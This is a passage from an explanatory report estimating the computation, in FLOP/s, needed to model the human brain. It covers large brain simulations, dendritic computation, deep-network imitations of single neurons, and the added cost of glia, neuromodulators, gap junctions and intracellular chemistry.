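| Ananthanarayanan and colleagues, 2009 | 1.6 × 10^9 | 8.9 × 10^12 | Point neurons | 147,456 processors | 643 per Hz |
| K computer, 2013 | 1.9 × 10^9 | 1.1 × 10^13 | Point neurons | 82,944 nodes | 2,482 |
| K computer, later run | 6.0 × 10^9 | 2.5 × 10^13 | Point neurons | 63,504 nodes | 322 |
| Lu and colleagues, human brain | 8.6 × 10^10 | 4.8 × 10^13 | Leaky integrate-and-fire | 14,012 graphics processors | 65 to 119 |
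| Golosio and colleagues, macaque visual areas | 4.1 × 10^6 | 2.4 × 10^10 | Point neurons | 32 graphics processors | 15 |
| Golosio and colleagues, random network | 2.3 × 10^8 | 2.6 × 10^12 | Point neurons | 1,024 graphics processors | – |
| Mouse cortex on Fugaku, 2025 | 9 × 10^6 | 2.6 × 10^10 | Biophysical | 145,728 nodes | – |
| Feng and colleagues, human brain | 8.6 × 10^10 | 10^14 | Leaky integrate-and-fire | 18,432 nodes | – |

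These machines are far larger than the arithmetic alone requires. With time steps of one millisecond, 86 billion integrate-and-fire neurons need about 10^15 FLOP/s, the rated speed of ten V100s. Lu and colleagues used 14,012 graphics processors and still ran at least 65 times slower than real time. Their model includes some extra arithmetic for its four types of synapse, but they attribute the bottleneck to memory and communication. Each spike goes to targets scattered across the machine, so processors spend much of their time fetching data or waiting for messages.

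The same problem arises with LineShine. Feng and colleagues used 18,432 nodes with a combined peak speed of 2.2 × 10^18 FLOP/s, but their simulation sustained 2.4 × 10^16 FLOP/s, about 1% of the peak. Multiplying a supercomputer's rated speed by the simulation's slowdown would therefore greatly overstate the arithmetic that a brain model needs.

Feng and colleagues report that their computation took about 48 minutes, but not how many seconds of brain activity it simulated. At the speed they sustained, it used about 7 × 10^19 FLOP. Running the model in real time would take 7 × 10^19 FLOP/s if the run simulated one second of brain activity, or 7 × 10^17 FLOP/s if it simulated 100 seconds.

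Simulating more biological detail takes much more computation. Feng and colleagues estimate that the Fugaku simulation ran at 7.3 × 10^15 FLOP/s, or about 8 × 10^8 FLOP/s per neuron. At that rate, simulating 10^11 neurons would take 8 × 10^19 FLOP/s, and more if the simulated mouse cortex ran slower than real time. This is hundreds of times the top of Carlsmith's range, but it applies to one detailed model and does not show that the brain's tasks require that detail.

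### Running a network and performing its tasks

None of the human-scale simulations can hold a conversation or recognise a face. They have roughly the right number of neurons, but no one has measured the connections that would let those neurons perform particular tasks. Feng and colleagues used brain scans to set how many neurons each small region contains and how strongly regions connect, then drew the weights of individual synapses at random. Storing all the synapses would have taken too much memory, so their program can recreate them from a random-number generator when needed. A network built this way contains nothing a person has learned, and it cannot learn because its weights never change. Feng and colleagues left out plasticity because they considered the evidence too limited to model it across the whole brain.

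The tests of these models are also much less demanding than tests of task performance. Lu and colleagues report a correlation above 0.65 between their model and a real brain during a visual task, but they had used brain data to adjust the model. Feng and colleagues acknowledge an apparent mismatch between the output of spiking simulations and fMRI, which tracks blood flow. Even a close match would not show that a model can do what the brain does. Carlsmith compares such a model to a program that predicts the common sounds, changes in volume and turn-taking of human conversation but cannot produce a meaningful sentence.

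Faster computers will not supply the missing measurements. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) treats recording neural activity, mapping connections and simulation as separate parts of the field. Tadashi Yamazaki, who worked on the Fugaku simulation, called it "only the first step", according to the biotechnology magazine GEN.

Chris Eliasmith's much smaller simulations do perform tasks. Using leaky integrate-and-fire neurons and time steps of one millisecond, they can recognise numbers and predict how a sequence of them continues, because his team chose the connections for those tasks. This shows that simple neurons are enough for some tasks a brain can do, but not that they are enough for all.

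## Experiments on how much a single neuron computes

Eliasmith's networks use point neurons, which add up their inputs as if they all arrived in one place. In a real neuron, the dendrites can alter signals on their way to the soma. Carlsmith considers this dendritic computation probably the largest uncertainty in how many FLOP/s firing decisions require. The highest estimate based on it, from a network trained to imitate one cell, is 2 × 10^10 FLOP/s per neuron, about 17,000 times as many as a Hodgkin–Huxley model requires.

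### How dendrites change their inputs

Inputs interact even in a dendrite that only conducts current. The current through a synapse is proportional to the difference between the local voltage and the voltage at which the current would stop, which is about 0 millivolts for an excitatory synapse. At a resting voltage of −70 millivolts, the difference is 70 millivolts. If one input raises the local voltage by 20 millivolts, the difference falls to 50 millivolts, so a second input next to it drives 29% less current than it would alone. Inputs on separate branches hardly interfere, so a synapse's effect depends on its position as well as its weight.

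Dendrites also contain channels that open when the voltage rises and can produce a spike within a single branch. Spikes from the soma can travel backwards into the dendrites. If one coincides with strong input to the distant branches, the neuron may fire a burst.

Much of the complexity comes from NMDA receptors. They respond to the neurotransmitter glutamate, but magnesium ions block their channels until the local voltage rises. With the constants that *Perceptron Learning and Classification in a Modeled Cortical Pyramidal Cell* uses for a rat neuron, about 1% of the NMDA conductance is available at −70 millivolts and 42% at −20. Each channel that opens raises the voltage and unblocks others, so a cluster of inputs on one branch can set off a local spike that the same inputs would not cause if they were spread out. NMDA currents also last longer than those of AMPA receptors, decaying over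 43 milliseconds rather than 1.7 in the same model. An input's effect therefore depends on which other inputs arrived nearby over the previous several dozen milliseconds.

### Recordings from tissue and living animals

In 2020 Albert Gidon and colleagues recorded from dendrites in slices of human cortex that surgeons had removed from patients. They found calcium spikes that were largest when the input just reached the threshold and smaller when it was stronger. The review *Dendrites and Efficiency* explains that such a response lets a dendrite compute exclusive-or (XOR), responding to either of two inputs but not to both together. A point neuron with excitatory inputs cannot do this, because if each input alone reaches the threshold, the two together will exceed it. But a computer can calculate XOR in one logical operation, so the finding shows that the point-neuron model omits something,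 not that including it would take much more computation.

Human dendrites are more active in only some respects. In layer 5, one of the deeper layers of the cortex, dendrites far from the cell body excite it less in human neurons than in rat neurons, even when the dendrites spike.

Recordings from living animals are rarer. Jason Moore and colleagues reported in 2017 that dendrites in rats spiked five times as often as the cell bodies of pyramidal neurons (the main excitatory cells of the cortex) during slow-wave sleep, and ten times as often during exploration. They suggested that dendritic spikes might account for most of neural tissue's energy use. If so, the spikes probably do something important, since energy is scarce.

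In July 2026 Attila Losonczy's team published recordings from the dendrites of place cells, neurons in the hippocampus that fire when an animal is in a particular location. *Dendrites compute independently of cell body* (Mesa, 2026) describes how the team imaged the voltage in different parts of each cell while mice explored a virtual environment for sips of water. When the team moved the reward, the cell body and nearby dendrites adjusted quickly, but distant dendrites kept a trace of the old location. In a completely new environment, the distant dendrites changed first and the cell body changed later.

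Losonczy said in the Scientific American article *Neuroscientists have vastly underestimated brain cells' computing power* that dendrites greatly expand what each neuron can compute. Gabrielle Girardeau, a neuroscientist who did not take part in the study, cautioned in Mesa's article that the cells in this part of the hippocampus are densely connected, so activity that looks like a dendrite's own computation may come from the surrounding network. The recordings show that a single voltage cannot describe the whole cell, but a model with a handful of voltages might be enough.

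The same article describes unpublished simulations in which synapses near the soma strengthened only after dozens of precisely timed pairings with spikes. Distant synapses strengthened without any spike from the soma if enough of them were active at once. This kind of learning rule depends on the local voltage, so a point neuron that predicted the cell's spikes correctly still could not implement it.

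### Predicting what a neuron will do

Researchers can also test how much detail matters by leaving some out and measuring how well the model still predicts the cell. Panayiota Poirazi and colleagues did this in 2003 with a detailed model of a pyramidal neuron. In their simplified two-layer version, each branch added its inputs and passed the sum through an S-shaped curve, and the soma then combined the branches in the same way. A version without the branch layer explained 82% of the variance in the detailed model's firing rate. Including the branch layer raised this to 94%, which cut the unexplained variance by two-thirds.

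In 2018, Balázs Ujfalussy and colleagues gave a detailed neuron model inputs like those in a living brain. They predicted its voltage with more than 90% accuracy by adding all the inputs and applying one curve to the total, a result more favourable to point neurons. The two results are compatible if branches matter most when many inputs arrive close together, which may not happen often.

Both groups tested simple models against more detailed ones, so their scores measure only how closely one simulation matches another. The neuroscientist Shaul Druckmann told Carlsmith that it is not obvious that even the detailed models capture what a neuron does. Tests on real cells avoid this problem, but experimenters usually inject current straight into the soma, which bypasses the dendrites. In one such test, a simple integrate-and-fire model predicted 60% of the spikes of a pyramidal cell and 82% of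 those of an interneuron, a type of cell with mostly local connections. Nobody can yet deliver an arbitrary pattern of inputs across a whole dendritic tree. A test without the right clusters of input will miss the effects that depend on them and make simple models look better than they are.

It is also unclear how accurate a prediction needs to be. Carlsmith guesses that reproducing a neuron's firing rate is enough in many contexts, but the timing of single spikes clearly matters in some. A model can score well on average and still fail where accuracy matters most, such as a vision model that is right about everything except the tiger in the bushes.

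A more direct test is whether model neurons can reproduce the behavior of a real circuit. About 30 neurons in the stomachs of crabs and their relatives produce rhythms that control the stomach muscles, and networks of Hodgkin–Huxley-type point neurons reproduce these rhythms well. Astrid Prinz and colleagues simulated more than 20 million versions of a three-cell model of part of this circuit and found that very different settings gave similar rhythms. But Eve Marder, an expert on the circuit, told Carlsmith that the real cells also move smoothly from one mode of operation to another, which most models cannot do.

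### What branches add to the cost

Dario Amodei, a technical adviser to Open Philanthropy, suggested a general reason to expect dendrites to add little computation. Many dendritic effects amount to adding a group of inputs and applying a nonlinear function, such as an S-shaped curve, to the sum. Suppose a neuron has 1,000 inputs, each addition costs one FLOP, and each nonlinear function costs ten. Carlsmith compares a point neuron with one whose inputs first go to ten dendritic subunits:

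Point neuron: 1,000 + 10 = 1,010 FLOPs

Ten subunits: 10 × (100 + 10) + 10 + 10 = 1,120 FLOPs

Each subunit adds 11 FLOPs, ten for its nonlinear function and one for adding its output at the soma. The ten subunits together raise the total by 11%. Because the dendrites form a tree, each input enters through one branch, and there cannot be more subunits than inputs. Even 1,000 subunits would bring the total to 12,010 FLOPs, about 12 times that of the point neuron. If each subunit received all 1,000 inputs, as units in an artificial network often do, the total would be about a million FLOPs.

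Several of the experts Carlsmith consulted found this kind of argument persuasive, though Druckmann did not. The argument assumes that each nonlinear function takes little computation and that signals flow towards the soma. Spikes that travel back into the dendritic tree violate the second assumption, but the branches still limit which parts of the cell can affect each other directly.

There is a bigger problem when a program charges for synapses only when spikes arrive, as Carlsmith's main estimate does. At 1 Hz, 1,000 synapses receive an average of one spike per millisecond, so adding the inputs takes one FLOP per time step instead of 1,000. If the program must still compute every subunit at every step, the nonlinear functions become the main cost:

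| Subunits per neuron | FLOPs per millisecond | FLOP/s for 10^11 neurons |
|---|---|---|
| None (point neuron) | 11 | 1.1 × 10^15 |
| 10 | 121 | 1.2 × 10^16 |
| 100 | 1,111 | 1.1 × 10^17 |
| 1,000 | 11,011 | 1.1 × 10^18 |

Ten subunits now multiply the computation required by 11 instead of raising it by 11%. The totals for ten subunits still fit within Carlsmith's range of 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s, but those for hundreds of subunits would not. Some of the experts he consulted thought a small number would be enough, and one recalled an estimate of about five.

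A program could save computation by skipping subunits that have received no recent spikes, but slow NMDA currents limit the saving. With 100 subunits of ten synapses each and a firing rate of 1 Hz, each subunit receives ten spikes per second. The chance that a spike arrived within the last 43 milliseconds is then about one in three, so the program could skip only about two-thirds of the updates. At 0.1 Hz, it could skip about 96%.

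### A deep network for one neuron

The strongest evidence for a much higher figure comes from a study that David Beniaguev, Idan Segev and Michael London released in 2020 and published in 2021. They sent random spikes to the 1,278 inputs of a detailed model of a rat's layer 5 pyramidal cell and recorded the voltage and spikes at the soma every millisecond. They then trained artificial neural networks to predict the soma's voltage and spikes from the input spikes.

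Standard networks, in which every unit receives the output of every unit in the previous layer, fitted badly even when large. A temporal convolutional network, which applies the same weights to a sliding window of recent activity, did much better. It had seven layers of 128 channels (parallel units) each and explained 94.6% of the variance in the soma's voltage.

The network predicted spikes with an AUC (area under the curve) of 0.991. AUC is the probability that the network rates a random millisecond with a spike above a random one without. Guessing would score 0.5, and a perfect predictor would score 1. High scores are easier to reach than they sound because spikes are rare. A neuron that fires once per second has 999 empty milliseconds for each one with a spike, so a predictor that wrongly flags 1% of the empty ones produces about ten false spikes for every real one.

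When Beniaguev and colleagues removed the NMDA currents from the cell, a network with a single hidden layer of 128 units could imitate it. The cell kept its branches and its other channels, so the difficulty had come from the NMDA currents. To imitate a cell with NMDA receptors, the network must account for which inputs arrived together, where, and how long ago. This matters much less when the receptors are removed, because most inputs then fade within a few milliseconds and have roughly the same effect regardless of neighbouring inputs.

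Carlsmith calculated the cost of the seven-layer network from its dimensions. Each channel looks back over 35 time steps of every channel below it, and each connection requires one multiply-add, which is two FLOPs:

First layer: 1,278 inputs × 35 steps × 128 channels = 5.7 million multiply-adds

Other six layers: 6 × 128 × 35 × 128 = 3.4 million multiply-adds

That totals roughly 10 million multiply-adds per millisecond, or 10^10 per second, which is 2 × 10^10 FLOP/s for one cell. For 10^11 neurons, the total is 2 × 10^21 FLOP/s, 20,000 times the top of Carlsmith's range. This estimate does not include learning, and it could be higher if the real cell is more complex than the detailed model.

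Beniaguev and colleagues described the size of their network as an upper bound and released their data so others could look for a smaller one. *Parallel functional architectures within a single dendritic tree* notes that performance had almost levelled off at four layers, but removing the network's other three layers would cut the computation by only about a fifth, because most of it happens in the first layer.

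### Smaller networks for the same cell

Spieler, Rahaman and colleagues (2023) achieved a far larger reduction in *The Expressive Leaky Memory Neuron* by changing the model's design. A temporal convolutional network has no memory, so at each step it must reconstruct the cell's state from recent inputs. Their model, the ELM neuron, has about 20 memory units whose values fade at different rates, as voltages and chemical concentrations do in a real cell. Every millisecond, a small network with one hidden layer uses the incoming spikes and the current memory values to update the memory units.

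The ELM neuron reached the same accuracy on the same data with about 53,000 trainable weights instead of 9.2 million. A second version first adds up neighbouring inputs along each of 45 branches, as in the tree-structure argument, and needed only 8,104. The smallest version with an AUC above 0.991 had 5,329. These models use nearly every weight once per millisecond, so doubling the number of weights and multiplying by 1,000 gives the approximate cost:

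| Network | Trainable weights | FLOP/s per cell | FLOP/s for 10^11 cells |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beniaguev's seven-layer network | 9.2 million | 1.8 × 10^10 | 1.8 × 10^21 |
| ELM neuron | 53,000 | 1.1 × 10^8 | 1.1 × 10^19 |
| ELM neuron with branches | 8,104 | 1.6 × 10^7 | 1.6 × 10^18 |
| Smallest version with branches | 5,329 | 1.1 × 10^7 | 1.1 × 10^18 |

Even these figures include many multiplications by zero. Nearly all of the ELM neuron's 53,000 weights connect its 1,278 inputs to 40 hidden units, and most inputs receive no spike in a given millisecond. The traces that spikes leave all fade at the same rate, so a program could keep one running total per hidden unit and add to it only when a spike arrives. The remaining work is mainly 1,600 multiply-adds between the memories and the hidden units. With smaller operations included, the total is about 4,000 FLOPs per millisecond, or 4 × 10^17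 FLOP/s for 10^11 cells. That is four times the top of Carlsmith's range but about 5,000 times less than his figure of 2 × 10^21 for the first network, so most of that figure came from the choice of network rather than from the cell.

The same data are also evidence against the simplest models. A leaky integrate-and-fire neuron trained on them reached an AUC of only 0.912. Spieler and colleagues set their threshold for an accurate fit at 0.991, based on what Beniaguev's network had achieved, and found that meeting it required between 10 and 20 memory units and a strongly nonlinear way of combining inputs. They caution that the size required depends on the threshold. No one knows whether the brain's tasks need a closer or a looser fit.

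### Predicting a cell and doing its job

A neuron that takes a large model to predict does not necessarily do a lot of useful computation. Carlsmith points out that predicting a hurricane may take a supercomputer, even though a hurricane cannot do what a supercomputer can. A neuron might likewise respond to its inputs in complicated ways that are of no use to the brain. In a locust neuron that helps the animal avoid collisions, the membrane's elaborate behaviour is thought to carry out a logarithm, a multiplication and an addition. A program could do the same calculation directly with a few dozen FLOPs.

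As a test, Beniaguev and colleagues proposed teaching a real neuron a task that their network could learn, such as recognising handwritten digits. Christiano was very sceptical that a single neuron could do it. *What can a neuron compute* (2026) reports a version of this test on a detailed model of a rat layer 5 cell. The method uses a deep network that imitates the cell to work out how to adjust the strength and position of each synapse, then applies those adjustments to the detailed model. After training, the model cell classified images and sounds much better than a leaky integrate-and-fire neuron. It also solved 10-bit parity, the task of telling whether ten binary digits contain an odd number of ones. Removing the NMDA currents or collapsing the dendrites made it perform much worse.

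This is good evidence that dendrites can perform useful computations, at least in the model. It is weaker evidence that the brain uses them this way, because the training method uses information about the whole cell that may not be available at a real synapse. The tasks also require far less than 2 × 10^10 FLOP/s; for example, a computer can solve 10-bit parity with nine XOR operations.

### Human neurons

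The cell that Beniaguev and later groups imitated came from a rat, and human neurons are larger. The review *Enhanced information processing in the human neocortex* gives an average total dendrite length of 11.6 millimetres for human pyramidal neurons in the upper layers of the cortex, compared with 5.5 millimetres in rodents.

Aizenbud, Yoeli and colleagues compared models of 12 human and 12 rat neurons in *What makes human cortical pyramidal neurons functionally complex*, a 2024 preprint of a study published in 2026. They trained the same three-layer network to imitate each model and used its errors to calculate a complexity index, on which an AUC of 0.999 scores 0 and an AUC of 0.9 scores 1. The human cells averaged 0.38 and the rat cells 0.22, which correspond to AUCs of about 0.994 and 0.997. The network's shortfall from a perfect AUC was therefore about twice as large for the human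 cells.

Total dendritic area alone explained 74% of the variation in the index. Synapses also mattered, because NMDA receptors in the human models respond more steeply to voltage. On one human branch, the response at the soma rose sharply once about 35 human-type synapses were active together, but rat-type synapses on the same branch produced no sharp rise.

In *The Secret of Human Intelligence May Lie in the Power of a Single Brain Cell*, an announcement from the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, Steigman (2026) treats a neuron that is harder to imitate as a more powerful computer. But as with the hurricane, being harder to imitate does not imply more computing power. The index also cannot be converted into FLOP/s. Its value depends on the network used for the test, although Aizenbud and colleagues found that the cells kept nearly the same ranking when they tried networks of other depths.

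A small network seems able to imitate even human neurons well. The three-layer network's AUC of 0.994 is higher than the 0.991 that Beniaguev's seven-layer network reached on the rat cell, though the comparison is loose because the cells and their inputs differ. The dendrites in the new models are also passive apart from their synapses, so they cannot produce the calcium spikes that Gidon's team recorded in human tissue. Accurate models of dendrites with the channels needed for these spikes are still rare, and it is unknown how much computation it would take to imitate a human neuron that has them.

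## Glia, neuromodulators and molecular signals

A model that exactly predicted every neuron's spikes from its synaptic input would still leave out much of what happens in a brain. About half of the brain's cells are not neurons. Chemicals drift between cells and change how whole groups of neurons respond, some neurons exchange electric current directly, and every cell contains a large network of chemical reactions. Many of these processes clearly affect behaviour, but they matter to an estimate in FLOP/s only if modelling them would noticeably raise an estimate that already covers spikes, synapses and learning. A process can have a large effect and still take little computation to model. For example, a radio's volume knob affects everything the listener hears, but a program can imitate it with one multiplication per sound sample.

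Carlsmith's best guess is that these processes add little. He relies mainly on his impression that computational neuroscientists treat them as secondary, and he admits that this view may come from outdated assumptions or the limits of experiments. He also compares each process with ordinary signalling between neurons in four respects:

- Speed. A program can update a slow process less often. But a slow process may involve many interacting variables, and Marder told Carlsmith that neuroscientists separate fast from slow processes partly for practical reasons, when in reality the two interact.
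- Spatial precision. If a signal affects a whole group of cells, a program can compute it once for the group. This saves less if each cell responds in its own way.
- Frequency. Rare parts and rare events usually need less computation, unless the rare part needs constant updating.
- Relevance to tasks. Researchers have seen many of these effects only in slices of tissue. But if an effect did matter in a living brain, they might not be able to tell.

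### How many glia there are

Glia are the brain's supporting cells. For half a century, neuroscientists believed that the brain had a trillion of them, ten for every neuron. At that ratio, if each glial cell needed as much computation as a neuron, modelling both would take eleven times as much computation as modelling neurons alone.

Von Bartheld and colleagues (2016), in *The search for true numbers of neurons and glial cells*, traced how this claim arose and spread. They found that microscope counts had always supported a ratio of about one glial cell per neuron, with 40 to 130 billion glia in the whole brain. The isotropic fractionator gives a total below 100 billion, but its count of non-neuronal cells includes the cells that line blood vessels. In BrainFacts' *How Many Neurons Are in the Brain?*, the neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel says these vessel cells are probably about 20%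 of the non-neuronal cells, which would leave about 69 billion glia.

Ben Barres, a specialist in glia, disagreed. According to Scientific American's *Know Your Neurons*, he calculated from changes in DNA levels in the developing brain that glia make up at least 80% of brain cells, or at least four per neuron. The ratio also varies by region and species. Plaza-Alonso and colleagues counted 1.5 glia per neuron in human temporal cortex but only 0.4 in part of the mouse cortex. With one glial cell per neuron, assigning each glial cell as much computation as a neuron would only double the total, a small change compared with Carlsmith's range, which spans a factor of 10,000.

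Glia also use little energy. Xiao-Hong Zhu and colleagues estimated in 2012 that a non-neuronal cell in the human brain uses about 3% as much energy as a neuron, and that neurons account for 96% of the energy used in the cortex's grey matter. Carlsmith argues that if glia did most of the brain's information processing while using so little energy, a brain with more glia and fewer neurons would have been more efficient. This is decent evidence that neurons do most of the processing, but weaker evidence about FLOP/s, which need not track energy use.

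### What astrocytes do

The evidence that glia process information is strongest for astrocytes, star-shaped cells whose thin arms wrap around synapses. They make up perhaps 20 to 40% of glia. Astrocytes do not fire spikes, but when neurotransmitter reaches one, its calcium level rises, and it may release chemicals that affect nearby neurons. Some calcium responses begin about 120 milliseconds after the neurons' activity, while others take seconds.

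Carlsmith cites an estimate that a human astrocyte contacts roughly two million synapses, but this cannot be typical if the cell counts are right. Walløe and colleagues give averages of 4.8 billion astrocytes in the neocortex for women and 7.8 billion for men. Astrocytes occupy separate territories, so they must divide the neocortex's 1.6 × 10^14 synapses among themselves, which gives each about 20,000 to 35,000. Suppose a program tracks the calcium level at every contact, updating it ten times per second with ten FLOPs each time:

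2 × 10^14 contacts × 10 updates per second × 10 FLOPs = 2 × 10^16 FLOP/s

This would fit within Carlsmith's range, though near the top.

The clearest example of glia controlling behaviour comes from zebrafish larvae, which swim forward when the scene below them drifts, as if to hold their place in a current. In 2019 Yu Mu and colleagues studied what the larvae do when swimming no longer seems to move them forward. In this kind of experiment, a gel holds the fish still but leaves its tail free, while a projector shows stripes drifting beneath it. In one condition, a computer tracks the tail and shifts the stripes as if the fish had moved forward. In the other, tail movements don't affect the stripes, and the fish first struggles harder, then gives up and stays still for tens of seconds.

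*Insights Into Central Nervous System Glial Cell Formation and Function From Zebrafish* describes how the team imaged calcium in both neurons and glia across the whole brain during this behaviour. Failed attempts to swim activated neurons that release norepinephrine, a chemical involved in arousal. The norepinephrine raised calcium in astrocyte-like glia. According to *From Synapses to Circuits, Astrocytes Regulate Behavior*, the calcium accumulated as a "failure signal". The glia then activated inhibitory neurons that stopped the swimming.

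Chen, Duque and colleagues (2025), in *Norepinephrine changes behavioral state through astroglial purinergic signaling*, found how the glia signal to those neurons. The glia release ATP, which cells also use as fuel, and enzymes outside the cells turn it into adenosine, which acts on the neurons. Activating the glia raised ATP even when a drug had silenced the neurons. Caffeine, which blocks adenosine receptors, made the fish give up less. A drug that stopped norepinephrine from raising calcium in the glia also reduced giving up, but did not affect the burst of effort before it. The glia therefore seem to control only the second stage of the response, giving up.

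These experiments leave little doubt that glia can matter to a task. But a program could do the same job with only a few FLOPs per update, by keeping a running total of recent failures and stopping the fish when the total passed a threshold.

### A model of memory in astrocytes

Kozachkov, Slotine and Krotov (2023), in *Neuron-Astrocyte Associative Memory*, propose that astrocytes could let a network store far more memories. Their model is an associative memory, a network that recovers a whole stored pattern from part of it. A traditional associative memory with N neurons and N² connections can store a number of patterns proportional to N. In the new model, an astrocyte wraps every synapse, and calcium or another molecule flows between its points of contact. The model stores memories in the strengths of these flows. Each flow links two synapses, and therefore up to four neurons, which lets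 the number of patterns grow as N³.

In one simulation, the network stored 25 small images, and Kozachkov and colleagues show it retrieving four of them. In another, they trained a version of the network to fill in pictures with about 40% of the pixels missing.

The extra capacity requires many more connections. A network of 1,000 neurons would have a million synapses, a million points where the astrocyte contacts them, and a trillion links between those points. Kozachkov and colleagues explain that storing K patterns of N bits takes about K × N adjustable numbers. The astrocyte increases capacity by adding more of these numbers rather than by storing more in each.

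The model's cost therefore depends on how many other contacts each contact communicates with. If the number is 20,000, about as many as a typical astrocyte has, and each link takes two FLOPs ten times per second, the human brain would need:

2 × 10^14 contacts × 20,000 links × 2 FLOPs × 10 updates per second = 8 × 10^19 FLOP/s

With one link per contact, the figure falls to 4 × 10^15, but the capacity also falls to that of a traditional network. Nobody knows whether real astrocytes have such detailed internal communication. Calcium diffuses to neighbouring points first, so a direct link between every pair seems unlikely. Kozachkov and colleagues suggest testing the model by hindering the spread of calcium inside astrocytes, which should significantly impair recall if the model is right.

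### Neuromodulators and neuropeptides

A neuromodulator is a chemical that changes the activity of a group of cells, often without passing through a particular synapse. Examples include norepinephrine, larger molecules called neuropeptides, and gases such as nitric oxide, which pass through cell membranes. Marder has shown that neuromodulators alter both the strength of synapses and the way neurons fire, so the same circuit can produce a very different output.

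These signals are also slow and imprecise. Neuropeptides can last for minutes and travel a few tenths of a millimetre, and nearly all of them act through receptors whose effects take from hundreds of milliseconds to many minutes. Gareth Leng and Mike Ludwig estimated in 2008 that a nerve ending they studied fires about 400 times for each packet of neuropeptide it releases. They called peptides "public announcements" from one population of neurons to another. In the zebrafish study *A neuron-glia circuit anticipates hypoxia to regulate organismal oxygen use*, destroying one cluster of norepinephrine neurons greatly reduced glia's brain-wide response to low oxygen.

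Recent work has changed the explanation of how norepinephrine acts, but the new mechanism doesn't look much harder to model. In *Norepinephrine Signals Through Astrocytes To Modulate Synapses*, Lefton, Wu and colleagues (2024) studied slices of mouse hippocampus, where norepinephrine weakens synapses by making them less likely to release neurotransmitter. Deleting one type of norepinephrine receptor from neurons made no difference, but deleting it from astrocytes eliminated the effect. The astrocytes again acted through adenosine. When the team used light to make norepinephrine fibres fire once per second, synapses weakened within 20 seconds, then recovered within two minutes of the light going off. *More Than Mortar* describes a similar pathway in fruit flies, so the mechanism is probably not limited to one species. A model could represent the effect as one slowly changing factor that scales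 neurotransmitter release at all the synapses in an astrocyte's territory.

A rough calculation shows how much computation chemical signals might need. Imagine dividing the brain's volume, about a million cubic millimetres, into cubes 0.1 millimetres wide and tracking 100 chemicals in each:

10^9 cubes × 100 chemicals × 1 update per second × 10 FLOPs = 10^12 FLOP/s

Adjusting each of 10^11 neurons for all 100 chemicals once per second, at one FLOP per adjustment, adds 10^13 FLOP/s. Using cubes 0.01 millimetres wide, about the size of a cell body, and ten updates per second would raise the total to about 10^16 FLOP/s.

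### Direct current, electric fields and axons

Some neurons are joined by gap junctions, channels that let current flow directly between cells. These electrical synapses pass signals in a fraction of a millisecond, often in both directions. In 2013 Stuart Trenholm and colleagues found that a network of retinal neurons coupled this way registers the leading edge of a moving object at nearly the same place regardless of the object's speed.

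Gap junctions are much rarer than chemical synapses, but current flows through them whether or not a neuron fires. Eliasmith told Carlsmith that a program could treat them as connections that update at every time step. With steps of one millisecond, each gap junction would need 1,000 updates per second, while a chemical synapse receives at most about one spike per second. At one FLOP per update or spike, 2 × 10^11 gap junctions, or about two per neuron, would need as many FLOP/s as 2 × 10^14 chemical synapses at 1 Hz. A more realistic update takes about three FLOPs to subtract the two voltages, multiply by the conductance and add the result. Ten junctions per neuron would then need 3 × 10^15 FLOP/s. The total could be lower, because some junctions link neurons so tightly that modellers treat the neurons as a single cell.

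Neurons also affect one another through the electric fields they create. The best evidence is a 2019 experiment by Chia-Chu Chiang and colleagues, in which a wave of activity crossed a complete cut between two pieces of hippocampus, but not when the electric field was cancelled. But the fields typically shift a neuron's voltage by less than 0.5 millivolts, while a neuron needs a rise of about 15 millivolts to fire, and in a living brain the constant arrival of other inputs may mask the fields' effect. If the fields did matter, computing them in 10^12 small cubes every millisecond, at ten FLOPs per cube, would take 10^16 FLOP/s.

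The signals axons send can vary in more than timing. A spike's height and width, and the voltage just before it, can all change how much neurotransmitter the axon releases. Some neurons in the early stages of sensory processing release neurotransmitter continuously, in amounts that depend on their voltage. In other neurons, the voltage often has to stay raised for 100 milliseconds to several seconds to affect release, and the effect may fade before reaching the end of a long axon. Representing these effects with one extra variable per neuron would take 10^13 FLOP/s if a program updated the variable ten times per second, or 10^15 FLOP/s if it updated it 1,000 times per second.

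### Chemistry inside the cell

The largest possible addition comes from the molecules inside cells. Upinder Bhalla, who models the chemistry of synapses, suggested in 2014 that chemical processes perform about 10^6 computations per second in each neuron:

10^11 neurons × 10^6 computations per second = 10^17 computations per second

At one FLOP per computation, Bhalla's estimate equals the top of Carlsmith's range but is only a hundred-millionth of Sandberg and Bostrom's 10^25 FLOP/s for tracking small molecules throughout the brain. Their figure is for simulating the chemistry in detail, regardless of its function, whereas Bhalla tried to count the computations it performs.

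Most of a brain cell's chemistry is probably upkeep. Liver cells also make proteins, repair membranes and burn fuel, and a model of thought has no obvious need to include these processes. The processes that do affect signalling tend to be slow, except for learning that depends on exact spike timing. According to Bhalla, many of the chemical computations at synapses take seconds, and biologists call a gene's response rapid if it happens within minutes. Two of Carlsmith's experts argued that because human neurons look much like those of very simple animals, evolution probably built the brain by recombining simple parts rather than by making each cell's computation more complicated.

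However, cell upkeep and signalling overlap. ATP fuels cells, but it is also a signal that makes zebrafish stop swimming when their efforts fail. *Emerging roles of astrocytes in hippocampal circuitry and behavior* describes how astrocytes respond to norepinephrine by releasing lactate, which supports neurons while they form memories. An estimate therefore can't exclude a reaction just because it also keeps the cell alive.

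Some researchers think molecules inside cells store memories too. Jonas told Carlsmith that he had heard no convincing argument for a limit on how much information a neuron can hold. Subhaneil Lahiri and Surya Ganguli argued in 2013 that theorists should treat a synapse as a system with many internal molecular states instead of a single number. Such claims affect estimates of how much memory a computer would need more directly than estimates of how fast it must be. A molecule that keeps the same state for a year takes up storage but requires no arithmetic until something reads or changes that state.

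The table below lists the figures for each process. Except for Bhalla's, they depend on illustrative choices about how many things to track and how often. The high assumptions, excluding the fully linked astrocyte, would together add about 1.4 × 10^17 FLOP/s, roughly half of the 3 × 10^17 that Carlsmith's high estimates total before rounding. The low assumptions would add about 5 × 10^13 FLOP/s, which would roughly triple his lowest total but hardly change his central estimate of 10^15.

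| Process | Low assumption | Added FLOP/s | High assumption | Added FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Astrocyte signalling | One running total in each of 2 × 10^10 astrocytes | 2 × 10^12 | A calcium level at every synapse | 2 × 10^16 |
| Astrocyte memory | Astrocytes store no memories | 0 | Every contact linked to all others in the same cell | 8 × 10^19 |
| Neuromodulators and neuropeptides | 100 chemicals in 0.1 mm cubes | 10^13 | 100 chemicals in 0.01 mm cubes | 10^16 |
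| Gap junctions | One for every ten neurons | 3 × 10^13 | Ten per neuron | 3 × 10^15 |
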